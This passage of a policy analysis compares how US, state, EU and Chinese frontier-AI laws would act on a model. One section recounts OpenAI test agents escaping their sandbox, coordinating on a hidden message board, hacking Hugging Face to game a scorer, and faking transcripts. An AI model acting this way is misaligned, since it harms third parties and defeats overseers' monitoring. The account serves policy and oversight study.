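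The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also make developers report stolen weights and loss of control even if nobody gets hurt. Large developers would need an annual audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a government-licensed assessor to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, though nobody yet knows how to make that comparison reliably.

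Section 8 would give the Commerce Secretary the power that Lutnick had improvised in June. The secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", even if the model is still in development or the company only uses it internally. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. The secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. The order expires after 45 days.
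2. A final order requires a written finding with reasons. It expires after 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only on a fresh finding.
3. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to a federal court in Washington.
4. The secretary must lift the order once the developer has met the conditions stated in it or the risk has passed.

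Congress would receive a copy of every order. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day.

The June suspension may not have been lawful under this bill. The secretary would have needed to find a present or impending catastrophic risk, with the same thresholds for casualties and damage as in SB 53. If the danger was help with a cyber weapon, it would have counted only if that help was not publicly available. Anthropic could have argued that other public models gave the same help. But the bill's separate exclusion for public information covers only information available from a source other than an AI model of this kind, so the government could have replied that rival models don't count.

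The bill has two weaknesses as a response to the June suspensions. First, the secretary would have to prepare a technical assessment before a final order only if the department had published relevant methods, so a department that had published none could skip the assessment. Second, the bill would make section 8 the federal government's only way to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, but Lutnick's letter cited military intelligence, and a future secretary could argue that an export order on that ground is still allowed.

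The FRONTIER Act would bar states from setting their own requirements on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Trahan's summary says the ban targets laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The summary does not mention the three-year limit from the June draft. The state laws are unaffected for now. The bill is still in the House committees that received it the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

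Representative Ted Lieu and colleagues from both parties proposed a narrower bill on the same day. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026) links the bill's timing to that month's break-in by OpenAI's agents.

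### The Senate draft and the November outline

Senate Majority Leader John Thune negotiated with Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. Stan wrote a few days later that the draft would let a company go to federal court to challenge a decision to block its model, but that the negotiators had not agreed how much power the government should have or who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts on testing.

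On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Encode, asked the Senate to let the government set binding safety standards, require independent audits and leave states free to go further. The last request conflicts with the draft's override of state laws. Federal standards stronger than SB 53 might be worth losing state laws for, but senators can't expect advocates to accept that trade before anyone has seen the text.

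On 19 November, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published the latest House plan, an outline for broad bipartisan legislation (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).

| Proposal | Main provisions | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Audits twice a year; three-year override of state laws on model development | Discussion draft; its frontier part became the FRONTIER Act |
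| FRONTIER Act | Emergency suspension orders; annual audits; override of state frontier laws | In House committees |
| Lieu's "kill switch" bill | Emergency shutdown orders by Homeland Security | Proposed in July; does not seem to have passed either chamber |
| Senate draft | Duty of care; power to block releases; override of state laws | No text had appeared by mid-September; no bill seems to have followed |
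| Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer plan | Broad AI safety legislation | Outline only |

Sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Until Congress passes one, the Commerce Department can send another developer the same kind of letter.

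## July 2026: OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face before any launch

The June order suspended two models that Anthropic had already launched. A month later, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in-house broke into Hugging Face, the platform where Moonshot and other developers publish their models' weights. OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage, so there was no launch for a regulator to approve or suspend.

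### Two months of warnings

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack software. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox whose only internet access was through an internal service that fetched software packages. It switched off the safeguards on its commercial models to measure the agents' full ability.

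None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Some tasks were impossible, and agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They left notes for one another in the package service, which became an improvised message board, and exploited flaws in the service to reach the internet. This behaviour had begun during training in May. The technical report from OpenAI gives the following sequence:

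| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet; around this time, an internal team notices the message board and the forbidden access |
| 26–27 June | Agents in a cyber test take over the package service; an alert goes off, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The service crashes; staff find the takeover and shut the service down |
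| 7 July | Cyber tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and get back onto the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a breach without knowing who was behind it |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to its agents' activity, and it connects them to the breach |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all use of the model mainly responsible |

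OpenAI's staff had therefore seen parts of the problem three times before the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders who dealt with the July crash did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI confirmed the number of attackers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

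In its first account, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents were trying to get the test's solutions. METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

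The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also accessed five customer datasets, according to Hugging Face's statement in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). There are no reports of injuries.

METR's investigation is good evidence of what the agents did. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They took no payment. However, they had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. OpenAI also limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, and the agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards and OpenAI's own investigation had worked. METR therefore could not say whether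 OpenAI should have acted on the warnings in May, which is one of the first things a court or regulator would want to know.

### One model in-house, one already released

Two models took part in the break-in. The main one was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Only a small number of employees used it. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol. In a summary of the investigation, the Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

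OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-5.6, one of the two models in the test, to selected partners on 26 June, 12 days before the agents regained internet access. By August it was selling the model commercially, but the copies in the test had weaker safeguards than the ones customers used. A third model, from the same family as OpenAI's later Astra, broke into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July but was not involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

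OpenAI later found that running a model with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, which these tests lacked, could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also had a system that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not use it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the August version of that system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

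### Was it reportable in California?

SB 53's duties on internal use applied to OpenAI before the test, but they did not require it to monitor its tests or get permission to run them. OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing during the attack, so it could not have reported the attack at the time.

OpenAI had to report the break-in only if it was a critical safety incident. Three of the four kinds require injury, death or catastrophic harm, so the break-in could qualify only as the fourth, deception of the developer. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined each part of that definition in July and were unsure about all of them.

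SB 53's exception for evaluations covers only tests designed to elicit deception, so it doesn't cover ExploitGym, which was designed to elicit hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstated the exception when it reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

More evidence of deception has emerged since July. METR found that agents had studied how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts, because they thought the scorer would read them. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents made it look as if they had run a different command from the real one. But these trials were small and easy to notice, and Greenblatt writes that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

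Under the act, the deception must subvert a developer's controls or monitoring, but OpenAI was not running its main monitoring system on these tests. Faking a transcript arguably still undermines any later review of it. If that argument fails, the definition perversely makes reportable incidents less likely for developers that monitor their models less.

Arnold and Llerena consider the last requirement the hardest to meet. The deception must demonstrate a materially greater catastrophic risk, but this break-in caused limited financial damage and no injuries. However, the requirement concerns the risk the incident reveals, so the damage itself does not have to be catastrophic. In under 13 hours, the agents went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" about loss of control.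 A cautious company could reasonably have filed a report.

California officials did not think OpenAI had to report the hack. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. METR published its evidence of faked transcripts 16 days later. If the hack had qualified, OpenAI would have had to report it by 4 August, 15 days after the company linked its agents to the breach.

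OpenAI does not seem to have filed a report under SB 53, although a spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, developers submit these reports confidentially, so outsiders can't easily check. Under the statute, as reproduced by CounselStack, the state's form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. OpenAI's voluntary post on 21 July was much more detailed, so a report might have added little.

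An earlier report would have been more useful. OpenAI's staff noticed the forbidden internet access around 26 May. If the law had required developers to report every sandbox escape within 15 days, even a harmless one, a report would have been due around 10 June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. The state still could not have stopped the tests, but somebody at OpenAI would have had to investigate the message board and explain it in writing. The leaders who dealt with the July crash might then have known about it.

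Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. The annual audits in SB 1047 might also have revealed that OpenAI did not monitor some of its riskiest tests. OpenAI's leaders opposed that bill, but the company has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

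### New York, the EU and China

New York's RAISE Act was not yet in effect, and it defines a critical safety incident the same way California's law does. As Arnold and Llerena point out, Illinois's SB 315 does too. A similar break-in in 2027 would therefore raise the same doubts in New York, where a developer has only 72 hours to report. The ban on unsafe deployment that Hochul removed would not have applied, because it did not count evaluating a model as deploying it. But the original act's list of incidents included critical failures of the controls around a model, so it would probably have covered this break-in.

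OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the break-in, but it is less certain that it had to. The AI Act probably does not cover the research model, because it was never on the market. The clearest basis for a duty to report is GPT-5.6 Sol, if OpenAI had placed it on the European market by then. A legal duty to report the whole break-in might therefore depend on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was responsible for about a twentieth of it.

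The duty to report may have another basis, because OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. If both came from the same pre-training run, the Commission's guidelines might treat them as one model, and the duty would be much clearer. Either way, a break-in at another company seems closest to the Code of Practice's category of serious cybersecurity breaches, which has a five-day deadline. Counting from 20 July, the report would have been due on 25 July. The Commission could not impose fines until 2 August, and even a power to withdraw GPT-5.6 Sol from sale would not have stopped OpenAI's internal tests.

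China's filing requirement would not have applied to a comparable test by DeepSeek or Moonshot, even if the company already had a filed chatbot and was testing its successor. The Interim Measures exclude developers' use of models that they do not offer to the public in mainland China. The security assessment before launch might not reveal the danger either, because it grades a model's answers and does not examine what hundreds of agents do with tools.

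Ordinary hacking laws could still apply in any of these places. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had deliberately done the same thing, it would probably have violated the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But criminal law usually depends on what a person knew or intended, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted the agents to attack Hugging Face.

### California's suit against OpenAI

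California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September, served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and its business arm, OpenAI Group PBC, as defendants. It relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on nuisance law, which lets the state act against conduct that interferes with rights shared by the public. Both laws are much older than SB 53.

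According to the complaint, OpenAI assured people that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, while it removed safeguards, broke its internal policies and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The complaint also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reported that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

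The state wants court orders requiring OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and end the nuisance. It also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the practices. The civil penalties would be $2,500 per violation for each defendant.

The complaint does not appear to include a separate claim under SB 53. Its caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, and its opening paragraphs do not mention SB 53. The state could still rely on SB 53 indirectly, because breaking another statute may count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. If OpenAI's "internal policies" include commitments in its published framework, breaking those commitments could also have violated SB 53 directly, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

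At $2,500 each, 400 violations would be needed to reach $1 million, but violations can add up quickly when a company repeats a misleading statement. In a 2022 case about the marketing of pelvic mesh implants, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 for each deceptive communication. But for OpenAI, court orders could matter more than the money, because a judge could order the company to change how it runs its tests, which no official can do under SB 53.

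OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to OpenAI's technical report and stronger safeguards and to the independent investigation, and promised to keep working with Bonta's office. In its complaint, however, California says that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages.

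OpenAI's point about other labs has some merit, because Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, and a court deciding whether OpenAI acted unreasonably may consider what its competitors did. But if every lab knew about the problem, an attack was also easier to foresee. Other companies' failures also would not make OpenAI's assurances about its own testing true.

The nuisance claim doesn't depend on those assurances, so it could succeed even if OpenAI never misled anyone. It is a difficult claim because a public nuisance has to affect a community or a considerable number of people, and the agents mainly harmed one company. According to the complaint, though, any product that depends on a computer system or an internet connection could be at risk next time.

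### Safety promises as evidence

For the deception claim, the state must show that OpenAI's public assurances differed from its conduct in a way that was likely to mislead people. It does not have to prove that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone. Much of the evidence about that conduct comes from OpenAI itself, which has acknowledged that its reasoning monitors did not run on these tests, that on-call staff let the June test continue, and that earlier warnings should have led to a faster response.

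The complaint and OpenAI's technical report differ on how OpenAI learned that it had lost control of its agents. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it found out only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. The technical report says that OpenAI's own alert on 19 July started the investigation, and that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day after finding the platform's credentials among the agents' files. OpenAI's version would make its monitoring look somewhat better, though the alert still came six days after the attack ended.

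Specific promises are the most useful to a plaintiff. If a company promised to monitor every test, proving that it failed to monitor one is much easier than proving that its monitoring was not "robust". OpenAI has made such promises since the break-in. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all trial-and-error training and all evaluations that give tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If OpenAI put these rules in its SB 53 framework, breaking them would violate the act even if nobody had been misled.

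SB 53 helps such suits because it requires large developers to publish a safety framework, so they can't avoid legal risk by saying nothing. They can still keep the framework vague, and a large judgment against OpenAI would give them another reason to do so. It might also discourage companies from voluntarily disclosing accidents. METR acknowledged that while drafting its report, it worried about giving developers a reason not to invite outside investigators next time. A broader legal duty to report incidents would reduce this problem, because companies that disclose voluntarily would no longer be the only ones exposed.

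The court had apparently not ruled on any of the claims by early December 2026, and a quick answer is unlikely.

### Does withholding a model make it safe?

After the research model, employees considered other models hard to control too. On 24 November, Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Some insiders thought this could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

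Keeping a model in-house reduces some dangers. Criminals can't sign up to use it, foreign labs can't learn from its answers, and the company can shut it down without cutting off customers. OpenAI stopped all use of its research model 12 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, and it locked away the weights.

But the model was in-house when it attacked Hugging Face, so withholding it from customers did not protect a company that had never agreed to take part in the test. A model in a laboratory may also have fewer safeguards than one on sale, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, and its developer may give it access to valuable internal systems. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

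Anthropic is right, and restricting internal work addresses the problem more directly than restricting sales. After Astra reached a critical safety threshold for cyberattacks in August, OpenAI also paused some internal work with the model until the company had stronger security controls, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI made that decision itself, and no American or European official had to approve the work before it resumed.

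Arnold and Llerena want laws to focus less on deployment and more on what developers do with unreleased models. They propose regular reports on those models, minimum standards for the underlying risk assessments, and an agency that can investigate after an incident. The minimum standards matter because SB 53 only requires developers to summarise whatever assessments of internal use they have done, so a company can reduce what it has to report by doing fewer assessments. Arnold and Llerena also object to state laws that limit officials' ability to share these summaries, since the federal government is better equipped to judge threats to national security.

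If Anthropic or OpenAI kept its best models in-house permanently, those summaries could become the state's main regular source of information about the models. California's transparency report and the EU's model report are both tied to launch.

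## One model under four regimes: where each law acts and what it can stop

Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, at a steady rate over 120 days. It uses the model internally for three months, opens it to the public as a service, and later releases the weights. The company earns $1 billion a year and has signed the EU's Code of Practice. For the Chinese rules, assume it is a Chinese company serving the public in mainland China. For the other three regimes, assume it is based in California, does some of its work in New York and sells in Europe. Assume also that New York's law is already in force.

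The run performs 2.5 × 10^24 operations a day, so it passes the EU's threshold of 10^25 on day 4 and the American threshold of 10^26 on day 40. Internal use starts on day 121, and the service opens on day 211.

In the text of SB 53 reproduced by AGORA, a frontier developer includes anyone who has started training a model and intends to exceed 10^26 operations. A company that planned the whole run therefore has duties in California from day 1. Day 40, when the run crosses that threshold, matters there only to a company that planned a smaller run and kept going. In New York, according to the State Senate's text, a large developer may not develop a model without a disclosure statement on file.

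In the EU, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that its model will pass 10^25, and it may know this before training begins. The notice is due by day 18 at the latest. Under the Code, the company then has four weeks to confirm its safety framework and another five business days to send the AI Office the unredacted text, so the Office should have it by about day 53.

| Stage | Regime | First duty | Who learns what | Who can say no | Penalty for ignoring the duty |
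|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | China | None | Nobody outside the company | Nobody | None |
| Training | California | Publish and follow a safety framework | The public reads the framework | Nobody | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Training | New York | File a disclosure statement and pay a share of costs | DIGIT learns who owns the company | Nobody, once the company has filed and paid | $1,000 a day for not filing |
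| Training | EU | Notify the Commission | The Commission learns that the model will pass 10^25 | Disputed before launch | Up to about $30 million |
| Internal use | China | None | Nobody outside the company | Nobody | None |
| Internal use | California | Send summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk | The Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Nobody | Up to $1 million per violation |
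| Internal use | New York | Send similar summaries | DIGIT | Nobody | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Internal use | EU | Assess and reduce systemic risks, if the Act applies | The AI Office, if it asks | Disputed before launch | Up to about $30 million |
| Public service | China | File and complete the security assessment | Official testers question the model | The CAC, before launch | Warnings, then suspension |
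| Public service | California | Publish a transparency report by launch | The public reads summaries of the risk assessments | Nobody | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Public service | New York | Publish a similar report | The public reads similar summaries | Nobody | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Public service | EU | Complete a risk assessment and report on the model | The AI Office reads the results around launch | The Commission, in practice after launch | Up to about $30 million |
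| Open weights | China | Register the export | The Ministry of Commerce learns of the release | Nobody yet; the ministry, if the draft licence rule takes effect | Depends on export law |
| Open weights | California | Keep following the framework; probably no new report | Probably nothing new | Nobody | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Open weights | New York | Keep following the framework; probably no new report | Probably nothing new | Nobody | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
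| Open weights | EU | Keep assessing and reducing risks | The AI Office, if it asks | The Commission, but it can't retrieve copies | Up to about $30 million |

The US Commerce Department might also try to suspend the service with an export control letter, as it did with Fable 5, whatever the state laws require.

California's gap at the last stage comes from the wording of SB 53, which requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model. This model is already on sale when the company publishes the weights, so if they are unchanged, the company can argue that it isn't deploying anything new. The report from day 211 might describe the risks of a service with filters and account bans, and the company might never have to publish a summary of the risks without those safeguards. A company that released the weights first would have to cover those risks in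 its report.

New York requires slightly more in the framework than California does. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) make a developer describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, whereas California requires it to describe how it "approaches" each one. A vague framework would be easier to challenge in New York, though neither state sets a limit on risk.

The thresholds may change. From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developers, though the legislature would have to make any change.

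### Forbidden political content

Suppose that the model answers a tenth of the political questions that Chinese officials want it to refuse. The Chinese standard calls for at least 95% refusals in a sample of 300, so the model can answer no more than 15 of them. On average it will answer 30. If the questions are independent, the chance that it passes anyway is

P(X ≤ 15) ≈ 0.0013, where X follows a binomial distribution with n = 300 and p = 0.1

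or about one in 800. The company would have to retrain the model and try again, and the CAC could hold back the service for as long as that took.

This is what China's approval system does best, and it works because the fault shows up in ordinary answers. But officials don't see the model until training and internal use have finished. If the company had posted the weights on day 121 without offering a service, the CAC's filing rules would not have required any test.

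California, New York and the EU would not treat these answers as a fault. The Code requires companies to assess harmful manipulation, but answering a question about a banned protest isn't manipulation.

### Expert-level help with cyberattacks

Now suppose the model's political answers are acceptable but it can give expert-level help with cyberattacks. It would probably pass the Chinese assessment, since the 31 risks do not include this ability and the tests do not involve tool use. At the export stage, the Ministry of Commerce would learn that the company was about to release the weights, but the registration form does not require a cyber test.

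California's law has a less obvious gap. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers "expert-level assistance" only with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A cyberattack counts when the model itself carries it out "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", or perhaps when the model has evaded its developer's or user's control. If a criminal gets attack code from the model, checks it and runs it against a hospital, the attack seems to fall outside the definition, regardless of how many people die. If the criminal instead has an AI agent attack the hospital unsupervised, the attack probably falls inside, provided that it could harm more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. That damage could include destroyed data, because the law covers intangible property.

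New York uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, so in both states the company could leave help for human hackers out of the risk summaries it publishes at launch. A careful company would report this ability, because large developers normally assess it and a model that can help an expert can often carry out much of the attack alone. But SB 53 defines a safety framework as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risks, so a company that broke a promise about human-directed hacking might argue that the promise was never part of its legally binding framework.

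The EU's rules fit this fault much better, because the Code requires companies to assess the risk of cyberattacks, whether a person or a model directs the attack. The companies have promised not to go ahead if they judge the risk unacceptable.

The dates show how much depends on the company's own decision. Say its testers find the ability on day 150, and it decides to launch with filters:

- Chinese officials need not hear about the finding at all.
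- If the company sent California its last quarterly summary on day 149, the next is due around day 240, a month after launch.
- The AI Office gets the model report around day 211.
- If the company releases the weights 11 days after launch, as Moonshot did with K3, anyone can download them from day 222.

The Commission would have 11 days to read the report, perhaps test the model, hear the company's arguments and restrict the model's release. It could act sooner if the company warned it earlier, but the Code's main report comes around launch.

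### Why make companies wait for approval?

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, ask whether frontier AI could have a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines. They define approval regulation as a regulator's power to require tests before a company takes its next step, and to use the results to decide whether the company may take it. China's filing fits this definition. The EU's rules don't, because a company has to test its model but doesn't need the regulator's approval to launch it.

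A veto gives companies a reason to produce evidence. If the regulator demands more proof of safety than the company would demand of itself, the company has to run more tests and run them as the regulator prescribes. The company also needs the regulator's trust for future products. A drug company that misleads the FDA about one medicine can expect closer scrutiny and longer waits for the next, and newer medicines usually earn the most. Frontier developers replace their models every few months, so they might care even more about a regulator's trust.

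Fines provide a weaker incentive. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that rich technology firms often treat them as "a budget line". California can fine the company in the example at most $1 million per violation, which the company earns in less than nine hours. If a new model brought in a tenth of the company's revenue, a month's delay would cost it over $8 million. The EU's maximum fine of about $30 million is a more serious threat, though the Commission has not yet fined any model provider.

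The idea of approval predates these frontier laws. In 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* suggested a government licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and potentially to develop one. AI Now Institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA* quotes the passage, which compares the licence to those in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. It also cites a January 2022 poll in which 52% supported advance approval of certain AI systems.

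The other argument for approval is that some harm can't be undone. A regulator that waits for evidence of damage will be too late if the damage is a pandemic or the spread of a dangerous model. In the example, the company can suspend the service in an afternoon, but it can't recall the weights once it has released them. The argument is strongest for the release of weights, yet none of the four regimes requires a company to pass an official safety test for that. China requires approval for the service but only registration for the release.

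Approval at launch would still not prevent harm during training and testing, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. Carpenter and Ezell point out that thieves can copy an unreleased AI model, whereas a failed medicine mostly sits on a shelf. They raise the possibility of requiring approval for large training runs, some kinds of later modification, or data centres. Each would require officials to make more decisions with less evidence, since nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet.

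### Can officials tell which models to refuse?

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that AI regulation should copy the FDA. A medicine is a fixed molecule, whereas developers and users can change a model's behaviour with further training or new tools, so it is hard to decide which version needs approval. Drug regulators also know many of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and have trials large enough to measure how often they occur, but AI has no established indicators of catastrophic risk.

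Tests also tend to cover dangers that people have already imagined. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American officials ran stress tests on the housing finance companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but did not test for a large enough fall in house prices. An AI regulator could make the same kind of mistake even if it had plenty of staff and the companies were honest.

But a test does not have to be very good to be worth acting on. Suppose that five models in 100 are too dangerous to release, and that a test identifies 80% of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 20% of the safe ones. The regulator would refuse four dangerous models and 19 safe ones, and would let one dangerous model through. If each mistaken refusal costs $100 million, the refusals are worth making when a dangerous release does more than $475 million of damage on average:

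(19 × $100 million) / 4 = $475 million

If models learn to hide their abilities and the test catches only 10% of the dangerous ones, that figure rises to $3.8 billion. A pandemic or an attack on a national power grid could still cost far more. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they show that the weakness of today's tests isn't by itself a decisive objection to approval. It is a much stronger objection to refusing models over moderate harms than to refusing them over catastrophic ones.

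If one country refuses dangerous models and another allows them, the work may just move there. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think international agreement would matter more for AI than for medicines. But they note that European drug regulation, once looser than America's, became stricter over time, so countries don't always compete to have the weakest rules.

Carpenter and Ezell's history of the FDA supports starting with weaker powers. The 1906 American drug law let the government inspect and remove medicines already on sale, but did not require approval for most medicines. American law began requiring review before sale in the 1930s and proof that a medicine works in 1962. Crises and better science contributed to each change. On this view, California's reports could eventually provide the knowledge that an approval system needs. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that waiting is dangerous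 because the first AI crisis might be hard to recover from.

### Why publish the evidence instead?

The experts Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 made an influential case for disclosure. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), proposes a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies publish information about their models and outsiders check it. It favors this approach partly because AI has no rigorous science of evaluation yet, and it wants policies that generate better evidence for later decisions. The report does not argue for or against any particular law.

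Bommasani and colleagues do not want legislators to wait for harm, and they count simulations, adversarial testing and the history of other industries as evidence alongside harm that has already happened. They also warn that early policy choices can be hard to reverse. This complicates the plan to start with disclosure and tighten the rules later, because companies will build their products and lobbying around the first rules.

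SB 53 adopted only part of the report's advice. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) says the report strongly emphasizes both public transparency and third-party risk assessments. The law requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but it doesn't require them to use any, so much of the verification in "trust but verify" remains voluntary.

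A New York State Senate bill sponsored by Andrew Gounardes would address part of this gap by adding outside verification to the RAISE Act. The developer would hire the verifier, which could not be its affiliate. The verifier would check whether the developer complied with its own safety framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

Publication has a clear advantage over a confidential filing because anyone can find a mistake. The Midas Project challenged OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex without needing official permission. Outsiders can't see the test results in China's filings or learn why a service had to wait. The advantage shrinks when companies redact the most informative evidence, as METR's reviews of Anthropic showed, and a published warning doesn't oblige anyone to act.

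Poor tests are also a problem for disclosure. If an official can't tell from a test whether a model is safe, neither can a journalist reading a summary of it. But disclosure handles disagreement better than pre-launch approval does, because several groups can examine the evidence and none of them has to give a final answer.

### Delay and political misuse

Approval can be slow, and officials can use it for purposes other than safety. Apple's long wait in China illustrates the first problem and, if the Financial Times's sources were right, the second. The American suspension of Fable 5 was fast, but the government never published the standard that Anthropic had to meet.

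In July 2026, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that "no one knows what made" Anthropic's and OpenAI's latest models "too dangerous to release". It argued that the White House's executive order might have created an "FDA for AI" in practice, with most of the usual faults of a vetting system and some worse ones.

The criticism of the secrecy is fair, but the episode does little to show that having no approval law protects a country from political misuse. The United States had no such law in June, and the government improvised with export controls. A statute could have required written reasons, a deadline and a quick hearing, as the FRONTIER Act would for emergency suspensions. Anthropic could then have contested the decision under known rules.

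*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for American legislation that combine the two approaches. Companies would assess a new frontier model's risks whenever they began training it or using it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models. The government could block internal training and use as well as commercial releases, through a defined administrative process that would limit arbitrary or secret decisions.

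For the model in the example, this would require risk assessments around day 1 and day 121, long before California's launch report. Officials would also have the power to intervene whether or not the model had launched. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), who writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubts that any procedure can remove contested judgments while risk assessment is so immature. Lifland still supports the power to block models, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh their own profits against risks to the public.

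### What anyone has measured
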